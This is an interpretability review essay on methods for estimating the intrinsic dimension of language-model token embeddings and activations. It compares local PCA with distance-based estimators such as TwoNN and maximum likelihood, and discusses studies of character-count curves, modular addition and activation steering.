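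Lee and colleagues did not find the claimed connection between low dimension and coherent meaning in Gemma2-2B. They suspect that ConceptNet is a poor fit for this model, whose vocabulary of 256,000 tokens includes many emojis, special tokens and non-English words. They may be right, but Gemma2-2B also has the widest range of dimensions, from about 10 to about 80 with 100 neighbours, so the connection is missing in the model that has the tokens with the lowest dimensions in the study.

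Another argument for relative values is that they often agree between models of the same family. Lee and colleagues computed the dimensions of the same 500 tokens in models of different sizes. The correlations between models ranged from 0.74 to 0.96 for the four GPT-2 models and from 0.50 to 0.99 for the input embeddings of five Llama 3 models. In Gemma 2, the two smaller models had a correlation of 0.52, but neither correlated with the 27-billion-parameter model (−0.09 and −0.03).

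A separate measure of local structure gave a consistent result. Lee and colleagues wrote each embedding as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours and found that most tokens had similar weights in different models from the same family.

These correlations suggest that the differences between tokens are real rather than sampling error, but they aren't evidence that any of the dimensions are low. Models in a family share a tokenizer and are likely to have similar training data, so any property of a token that depends on how people use it could produce the same agreement. Lee and colleagues leave what determines a token's dimension to future work.

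It seems that the 95 per cent count can rank tokens by how concentrated the variance around them is, at least in GPT-2. But the claim that embeddings lie on a low-dimensional manifold depends on the absolute values of the count, so if only the relative values are meaningful, the counts are not evidence for that claim.

### Circles in a 16-dimensional network

Mackey and colleagues trained a network with known geometry, which makes it possible to test whether neighbour-based PCA works on a trained network. Its activations have only 16 coordinates, and it performs two tasks at once. It adds numbers modulo 53, so that 50 + 5 gives 2, and it reproduces a list of eight numbers, most of them zero.

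Networks that learn modular addition often place the numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency *f*, the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*fa*/53, so counting from 0 to 53 goes around the circle *f* times. This network mainly used frequencies 10 and 19. With the list set to zero and only the numbers to be added varying, 99.5 per cent of the variance lay in four dimensions, two for each circle. When only the list varied, 99.7 per cent lay in eight dimensions.

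They then compared two ways of finding the tangent space at an activation. One was PCA on the activation's nearest neighbours. The other, which they call the pushforward, finds the directions at the network's input and calculates where the network sends them:

1. Take a token's nearest neighbours among the input embeddings and use PCA to find the directions in which they vary. Collect these directions as the columns of a matrix B.

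2. Compute the Jacobian J, the table of how fast each coordinate of the activation **h** at layer ℓ changes when each coordinate of the input embedding **h**₀ changes.

3. Multiply the two matrices and keep the leading left singular vectors, up to a chosen fraction *p* of the total squared singular values:

$$J = \frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_\ell}{\partial \mathbf{h}_0}, \qquad JB = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\sum_{i \le q}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} \ge p$$

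The first *q* columns of U are the estimated tangent directions. The deeper layer needs no neighbours, because the Jacobian can be computed from the input and the network's weights.

Mackey and colleagues checked the estimates using the fact that a circle's radius is perpendicular to its tangent. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore erase its position on the circles and keep the list, which the network represents along straight directions. Projecting it onto the normal space should erase the list and keep the position.

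The pushforward separated list reproduction from addition almost perfectly, even with input directions estimated from only four neighbours. After projection onto the tangent space, the network still reproduced the list but did no better than chance at addition. After projection onto the normal space, it could still add but was much worse at reproducing the list. Tangent spaces estimated from neighbouring activations gave a noisier separation and worse performance.

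Mackey and colleagues attribute the errors to neighbours whose nonzero entries are in different positions in the list. Each combination of nonzero entries lets the activations vary in a different set of directions, so a neighbourhood that contains several combinations mixes their tangent spaces. This is the additive mixture of manifolds described earlier, in a case where the parts are known.

Neighbours in activation space also need not be consecutive numbers. If the two circles have the same size and nothing else varies, the formula for the angles gives 9 and 31 as the numbers closest to 20, while 19 and 21 are more than three times as far away. The 53 points are scattered over a torus, the doughnut-shaped surface that the two circles form together. Local PCA with more than a few neighbours would therefore find at least two dimensions, although an analyst might expect one because a single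 number determines both angles.

This was an easy case in many ways, with 16 coordinates, nearly perfect circles and enough room to keep the two tasks in separate directions. Neighbour-based PCA is unlikely to do better in a language model with thousands of coordinates and many more concepts. However, the experiment compared tangent directions rather than 95 per cent counts, so it doesn't show how large the error in a dimension estimate would be.

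The pushforward also has limits. In a language model, it starts from nearest neighbours among the token embeddings, where Lee and colleagues found that it took dozens of components to reach 95 per cent of the variance. It also describes how an activation would respond to small changes in the input embedding, including changes that no actual token produces. Mackey and colleagues note that PCA on real activations suits shapes that appear only in the middle layers better, such as the circles for weekdays and hues.

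### The character-count curve

The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the best-documented case of a one-dimensional manifold in a large model, but neither of its reported dimensions comes from local PCA. Gurnee and colleagues computed one average activation for each of 150 character counts and found that six principal components reach the 95 per cent variance threshold for the whole set, which makes 6 a global dimension. The intrinsic dimension is 1 because they built the set by varying only the character count.

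The dimension of the subspace depends on which vectors the analyst uses. Gurnee and colleagues also trained 150 probes, each to detect one character count, and ran PCA on the probes' weights. The first six components held only 82 per cent of the variance, so a 95 per cent threshold would have given a dimension above six for the same concept.

A simple model can explain the twists in the curve. It consists of 150 unit vectors arranged in a ring, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to vectors further away. This arrangement needs about as many dimensions as there are vectors. Keeping only the five leading eigenvectors of the similarity matrix turns the ring into a rippled curve, in which vectors a moderate distance apart point away from each other and vectors further apart are slightly similar again. The average activations, the probes and the sparse features all show this pattern.

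This model also gives a rough idea of how local PCA would perform on the averages. Apart from a constant, the five-dimensional ring consists of waves that complete one or two cycles around it. If both frequencies have equal weight, the 95 per cent threshold gives a dimension of 1 only when the neighbourhood covers less than about 15 per cent of the ring, or 22 of the 150 points. With 50 neighbours, a common choice, the rule would overestimate the curve's dimension even without noise.

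Applying the method to individual tokens would be harder, because a neighbourhood of 22 counts is not much wider than the error in the probes' estimates of the character count. Those estimates are typically off by about five, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign of noise in the representation itself.

What sets this case apart from the token embeddings is the causal evidence. Gurnee and colleagues removed the leading components of the averages from the activations in one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break, and hardly changed otherwise. In another test, they took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and changed the count that the activations encoded:

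$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{42} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_{c}$$

Here **μ**_c is the average activation for a count of *c*. They made the change in three early layers, at the last two tokens. A change within the six-dimensional subspace alone was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. So the model used the components that PCA selected by variance.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* reports a similar curve in another model, Llama-3.1-8B. The average activations for each count form something like a helix in the first three components. As the count grows, they rotate in the plane of two components and increase almost steadily along the third.

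### Curved geometry that a model may not need

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, question how much such curves explain. They do not dispute the line-breaking result, but studied another task, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has to name the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations for these numbers also lie on a curve, but the model seems to compare them using straight directions.

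Hindupur and colleagues' main method was to run the model on two prompts and copy part of an activation from one run into the other. For example, when they copied from a prompt with the numbers 60 and 10 into a prompt with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The copied part carried the information that the first number was larger, but not the number 60 itself. They found that copying the component along a single direction in layer 13 often had this effect, even though the activations follow a curve in the leading principal components.

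They traced the rest of the computation from there. One attention head, a part of the network that moves information between tokens, copies the first number to the position of the second. The two numbers *y*₁ and *y*₂ then add up in a plane:

$$\mathbf{x} = f_1(y_1)\,\mathbf{v}_1 + f_2(y_2)\,\mathbf{v}_2$$

The directions **v**₁ and **v**₂ are nearly perpendicular, and each function *f* maps a number to a position along its direction. Twelve neurons in layers 14 and 15 compare the two numbers. Some work only within a limited range, and later ones combine their outputs into a comparison that works for all pairs. The result lies along a single direction. With three numbers, the model again used one direction for each.

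The disagreement with Gurnee and colleagues is mostly about span dimension, because a number has intrinsic dimension 1 whether it lies on a twisting curve or a straight line. Hindupur and colleagues add that a model may use only one of the several dimensions that a global count of the curve includes. A local count at the position of the second number should be at least 2, because both numbers vary there.

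The leading principal component was the direction that mattered for the second number, but PCA did not find the one for the copied first number. For that, Hindupur and colleagues had to use distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until copying activations along it changes the model's answer in the intended way. They warn that this method can find shortcuts that the model does not normally use, although the attention head and neurons they identified make this less likely.

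They also show only that these directions are sufficient to change the answer. The model might still be able to do the task without these directions, using another mechanism that could involve the curve. They limit the claim to ordered quantities such as size, so it does not cover cycles such as the days of the week.

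## Checking the estimate and the manifold assumption

A 95 per cent dimension can be wrong because of the estimator, because the points do not form a manifold, or because the network does not use the directions that PCA found. To check for these problems in turn, an analyst can compare the count with a distance-based estimate, look at how the local counts vary from place to place, and alter the activations to see whether the output changes.

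### Estimating dimension from distances

Local PCA measures the directions in which neighbours spread, while distance-based estimators measure how fast the number of neighbours grows with the radius. Doubling the radius doubles that number on a curve, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2^*d* on a flat *d*-dimensional manifold.

TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues proposed in 2017, needs only the distances *r*₁ and *r*₂ from each activation to its two nearest neighbours. Suppose the density is constant within *r*₂. The first neighbour is then equally likely to lie anywhere in that ball, and the chance that it lies within *r*₂/*m* is the ratio of the two volumes, *m*^(−*d*). The ratio μ = *r*₂/*r*₁ therefore follows the distribution

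$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\frac{\log(1 - F(\mu))}{\log \mu}$$

The density cancels out, so it can differ between regions as long as it is nearly constant around each point. To estimate *d*, the analyst computes the ratio for every activation, estimates F(μ) as the share of activations with a ratio of at most μ, and plots −log(1 − F) against log μ. The estimate is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin. The median ratio is 2^(1/*d*), which is 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a surface and 1.014 in 50 dimensions, so high estimates depend on tiny differences in distance.

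The maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel (2004) applies the same reasoning to *k* neighbours of one point. If T_j is the distance to the *j*-th nearest, the logarithm of T_k/T_j averages 1/*d*, so the estimate at **x** comes from

$$\frac{1}{\hat{d}(\mathbf{x})} = \frac{\log(T_k/T_1) + \log(T_k/T_2) + \dots + \log(T_k/T_{k-1})}{k-1}$$

For neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the three logarithms average 0.79 and the estimate is 1.27. If the distances were the square roots of those numbers, as they might be on a surface, each logarithm would halve and the estimate would double to 2.53. Both estimates are high because they use only four neighbours. The formula overestimates by 50 per cent on average at *k* = 4 and by about 2 per cent at *k* = 50.

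The local estimates have to be combined into one number. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, give two options, the ordinary mean and the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of 1/*d*. For local estimates of 1 and 3, the ordinary mean is 2 and the harmonic mean is 1.5, so a report should state which one it used.

Neither estimator has a variance threshold. However, both assume that the manifold is flat and evenly filled over the distances they use.

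### How the estimators differ on known shapes

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux ran both estimators alongside local PCA, which again used the Fukunaga–Olsen rule. These are some of their average estimates. The artificial datasets have 2,000 points unless stated otherwise, and the noise has variance 0.01 per coordinate.

| Data | Expected dimension | Local PCA | TwoNN | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
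| 10-dimensional sphere | 10 | 10.01 | 9.40 | 8.89 |
| 20-dimensional sphere | 20 | 19.70 | 16.74 | 15.12 |
| Deformed sphere, 500 points | 3 | 5.83 | 3.05 | 3.36 |
| 5-dimensional sphere, noisy | 5 | 8.40 | 7.77 | 6.22 |
| Helix, noisy | 1 | 2.85 | 3.01 | 1.88 |
| Images of a head | 3 | 10.05 | 3.49 | 4.34 |
| Spoken letters | 16–22 | 34.44 | 9.11 | 14.29 |

Local PCA loses the least accuracy as the true dimension rises. On spheres of 2 to 20 dimensions with 1,000 points each, its estimates stayed close to the true dimension, while those from TwoNN, maximum likelihood and three other estimators fell increasingly below it. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux suggest that PCA needs only about *d* points to find the *d*-dimensional tangent space, whereas distance-based methods need small neighbourhoods that contain many points.

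Curvature that varies from place to place has the opposite effect. When the researchers made a three-dimensional deformed sphere more irregular, local PCA and its curvature-adjusted version lost more accuracy than the other methods. TwoNN works well on such shapes because it uses only each point's two nearest neighbours, and the surface is close to flat over such short distances.

The same property makes TwoNN vulnerable to noise, because noise affects the shortest distances most. In a test on a five-dimensional sphere with gradually increasing noise, TwoNN and DANCo were more sensitive to the noise than the other estimators. But the table gives little reason to trust local PCA on noisy data, since local PCA has a larger error than TwoNN on the noisy sphere.

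Two errors can also cancel. Adding noise to the 20-dimensional sphere raised the maximum-likelihood estimate from 15.12 to 19.00, which is almost correct. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux call such improvements an artefact, and an analyst who saw only the second estimate could not detect it.

Activations probably resemble the data in the last two rows most, because those datasets also have many coordinates (4,096 for the images and 616 for the recordings of spoken letters). On both, local PCA gives much higher estimates than the distance-based methods. For the letters, the local PCA estimate is above the expected range and the distance-based estimates are below it.

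Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux recommend TwoNN and curvature-adjusted PCA as default choices, with DANCo as a third estimator when the two give different results. But curvature-adjusted PCA gave an estimate of 54 on the spoken letters, so the pair may work badly for activations.

If local PCA gives a much higher estimate than TwoNN, such as 10 against 3, the likely causes are curvature or many small eigenvalues that add up. A smaller neighbourhood should reduce the part of the gap due to curvature. If both estimates are high, noise may be the cause. In that case, discarding a random half of the activations should lower the TwoNN estimate, because the nearest neighbours are then further apart and noise has less effect on the estimate. GRIDE, which Joshi and colleagues also used, gets a similar effect without discarding activations by using the ratio of the distances to two more distant neighbours.

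### Values from language models

Ruppik and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, applied TwoNN locally to the last layer of RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words. They sampled 60,000 token activations after removing duplicates and ran TwoNN on the 128 nearest neighbours of each. They then fine-tuned the model on the MultiWOZ dialogues and repeated the measurement.

After fine-tuning, the average local dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations on MultiWOZ text that the model had not trained on, but changed by 0.1 or less on Wikipedia and Reddit comments. So fine-tuning changed the local geometry mainly for text like its training data.

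In a second experiment, Ruppik and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 197. Networks on this task can memorise the training examples long before they generalise to new ones. In the runs that generalised, the average local dimension of the training activations rose, then dropped at about the time accuracy on new examples began to improve. Both results compare estimates made by the same estimator with the same settings, so a constant bias would have little effect on the comparisons.

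Joshi and colleagues also looked at relative changes. Across 28 models answering multiple-choice questions, the dimension of the last token's activations typically rose through the early layers, peaked and then fell. For most models, the peak was close to the layer where the model's answer first became readable.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, report TwoNN estimates of intrinsic dimension between 34 and 53 for activations from a data set about sycophancy, far below the number of activation coordinates in the models they studied. They take this as support for a low-dimensional manifold. But the prompts differ in much more than sycophancy, so under the additive model the estimates reflect all of that variation.

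The TwoNN estimate of 34–53 is not directly comparable with a 95 per cent dimension, so the smaller number does not necessarily mean a simpler manifold. TwoNN measures dimension at the distance of the second neighbour and local PCA at that of the *k*-th, which may be much further away. The two methods also treat directions with little variance differently. A strip five times as long as it is wide has a 95 per cent dimension of 1, but TwoNN gives about 2 if the points are much closer together than the strip's width.

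The two methods also give different values for pure noise. With 50 neighbours in 4,096 dimensions, local PCA gives noise a 95 per cent dimension of 46. By a rough calculation, TwoNN would give about 400 for 7,200 such points, the size of the training sets in *MANCE*. An estimate of 45 is therefore about what noise produces under local PCA, but far below the noise value under TwoNN.

The same calculation weakens the case for a manifold. Noise confined to 50 equal directions would give a TwoNN estimate of about 35, and noise in 100 directions about 55, so a flat cloud could produce the whole range that Avitan and colleagues found. Their separate evidence for curvature is that directions fitted locally to the concept point well away from a single direction fitted globally.

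A fair comparison runs both estimators on the same activations, and then on random points with the same covariance matrix.

### Where the points do not form a manifold

Every estimator described so far returns a number whether or not the data lie on a manifold. A simple example of failure is two perpendicular lines that cross. Each line has dimension 1, but a neighbourhood centred on the crossing has equal variance along both, so local PCA gives 2.

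If the points lie evenly along the lines and the neighbourhood has radius *h*, the 95 per cent dimension is 2 for every base point within about 0.89*h* of the crossing, and 1 elsewhere. Shrinking the neighbourhood shortens the affected stretch but does not remove it. This distinguishes a crossing from curvature, because on a smooth noiseless curve a small enough neighbourhood gives 1 everywhere.

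The 95 per cent threshold would also miss a crossing of two lines if the angle between them is small. When the lines meet at an angle φ, the second component's share of the variance is sin²(φ/2), which is below 5 per cent when φ is less than about 26 degrees.

Distance-based estimators fail to detect a crossing, whatever its angle. Four arms leave the crossing instead of two, but the number of points within a distance *r* is still proportional to *r*, so maximum likelihood gives about 1. We would therefore expect local PCA to give 2 and distance-based estimators to give 1 at a crossing. We would expect the same at a bend, but shrinking the neighbourhood distinguishes the two cases.

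Robinson and colleagues (2025) tested the manifold assumption on token embeddings. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the embeddings often violated the assumption, with statistically detectable local structure that a single smooth manifold can't have. The embeddings also often violated a looser model, the smooth fibre bundle, in which a copy of the same small space is attached to each point of a manifold.

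This finding bears directly on the counts of 508 to 635 for GPT2-medium tokens, which depend on the assumption that a token's neighbourhood has a single, well-defined intrinsic dimension. It is less relevant to activations in later layers, and even less relevant to averages from a controlled template.

Bernas and colleagues respond with a weaker assumption, that the embeddings within a small enough semantic neighbourhood lie near one low-dimensional manifold or a union of a few. Local PCA can still work away from the places where these manifolds meet, but we can no longer assume that a single number describes the whole set.

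### What the spread of local estimates can reveal

If the data lie on one manifold, with little noise and enough neighbours, almost every base point should give the same dimension at the 95 per cent threshold. If 70 per cent of the points give 1, 25 per cent give 4 and a few give 2 or 3, the estimates suggest that the data contain a curve and a four-dimensional piece.

If the base points with high counts form a region of their own, the set probably contains pieces of different dimension, and the analyst should estimate the dimension of each piece separately. If they lie in a narrow band between regions with low counts, and the band narrows as *k* falls, two pieces probably cross or touch there. One group may also consist of punctuation or come from a different template.

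For estimators that return fractions, some of the spread is sampling error. If the 128 ratios in each neighbourhood used by Ruppik and colleagues were independent, local estimates on a single manifold would have a standard deviation of about 9 per cent of the mean. They found a wide spread across models and data sets, and interpret it as a sign that the activations consist of regions with different local geometry. Differences in noise, density or curvature could also widen the distribution, so spread alone doesn't prove that the activations consist of several pieces.

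Data that do not lie on a manifold can also produce a single peak. For example, a neighbourhood might contain two tight clusters of equal size with nothing between them. If the gap between the clusters is more than about 8.7 times the typical distance of a point from its cluster's centre, the direction across the gap holds over 95 per cent of the variance and the count is 1, as it would be for a curve. Plotting the neighbours' positions along the first component distinguishes the two cases, because points on a curve fill the range while clusters leave the middle empty. For weekdays, where the model may have seven separate states, this plot should come before any claim that the states form a circle.

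### Testing whether the network uses the directions

Even if the manifold is real and its estimated dimension is correct, the network may not use the variation along it. Testing this requires changing an activation and running the rest of the network.

Let the columns of V be the *q* components that the 95 per cent rule kept, and **ȳ** the neighbourhood mean. An activation **x** then has two edited versions:

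$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{keep}} = \bar{\mathbf{y}} + VV^{\top}(\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{y}}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_{\text{remove}} = \mathbf{x} - VV^{\top}(\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{y}})$$

Two edits to the activations test whether the network uses the retained directions. The first keeps only the variation along those directions, and the second removes it. If the network's answer about the concept survives the first edit and changes under the second, the retained directions carry the information needed for the answer. If the answer fails under the first edit, the discarded 5 per cent of the variance matters. If the answer survives the second, the network may not use these directions, or the same information may be available at another token. The test also needs a control that removes an equal length along random directions, because a large enough change to an activation can disrupt almost any output.

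Mackey and colleagues ran a test like this on their modular-addition network, where they knew what each direction should do. Avitan and colleagues came closest to this in large language models. They were studying concept erasure, which means changing activations until a classifier can no longer recover one concept, while keeping other concepts readable. They found the direction that most affected the classifier, projected it onto local PCA directions from unedited activations, and moved the activation a short way along the projected direction. They used TwoNN to set the number of PCA directions, with a minimum of eight.

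They compared the projected edits with edits that could go in any direction, across 13 language models and three concepts. Edits were allowed to lower accuracy on a related concept by at most three percentage points. The projected edits left the classifier at chance on average and stayed within this limit in 37 of 39 cases, while the unprojected edits left the classifier 9.8 points above chance and stayed within the limit in 30.

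The result favours local PCA directions, but the two versions differed in step size as well as projection. The unprojected version used one step size for all activations, while the projected version limited each step to a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours. Part of the gain may come from that limit. The scores also come from classifiers trained on the activations, so they measure which information remained, not whether the model would have used it.

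*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026) measures the model's output directly. Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve **s** through the averages.

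To move from one answer to another, they replaced the activation with points along a path. If **h**₀ and **h**₁ are the two averages, and *u*₀ and *u*₁ their positions on the curve, the two kinds of path are

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{line}}(t) = (1-t)\mathbf{h}_0 + t\mathbf{h}_1, \qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{curve}}(t) = \mathbf{s}\big((1-t)u_0 + t u_1\big)$$

with *t* running from 0 to 1. On an ideal circle of seven days, Tuesday and Friday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight path is then only 0.22 radii from the centre, far from every activation the model normally produces.

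Wurgaft and colleagues took 50 steps along each path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved through the answers in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent answers, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single answer in the set.

They also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities, measuring the difference between two distributions *p* and *q* by the Hellinger distance:

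$$d_H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \left\| \sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q} \right\|$$

Distances along the activation curve matched distances along the output curve much better than straight-line distances did:

| Concept | Correlation, along the activation curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

When the researchers searched for activations that would move the output along its own curve, the solutions followed the bend of the activation curve. This is good evidence that position along the curve affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the dimension is 1, because they chose to fit a curve with one coordinate and could have missed a second coordinate that also affects the output. Layer 28 is also late in a 32-layer model, where Gupta and colleagues would expect smooth changes even between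 separate states.

To test a local count, the analyst would use much shorter steps. The analyst moves the same small distance from one activation along each retained component and several discarded ones, and records the Hellinger distance between the outputs before and after each move. Suppose the 95 per cent dimension is 2. If a third component changes the output as much as the first two, the count has left out a direction that affects the output. If only the first has any effect, the second may reflect curvature, noise or another concept in the same text.
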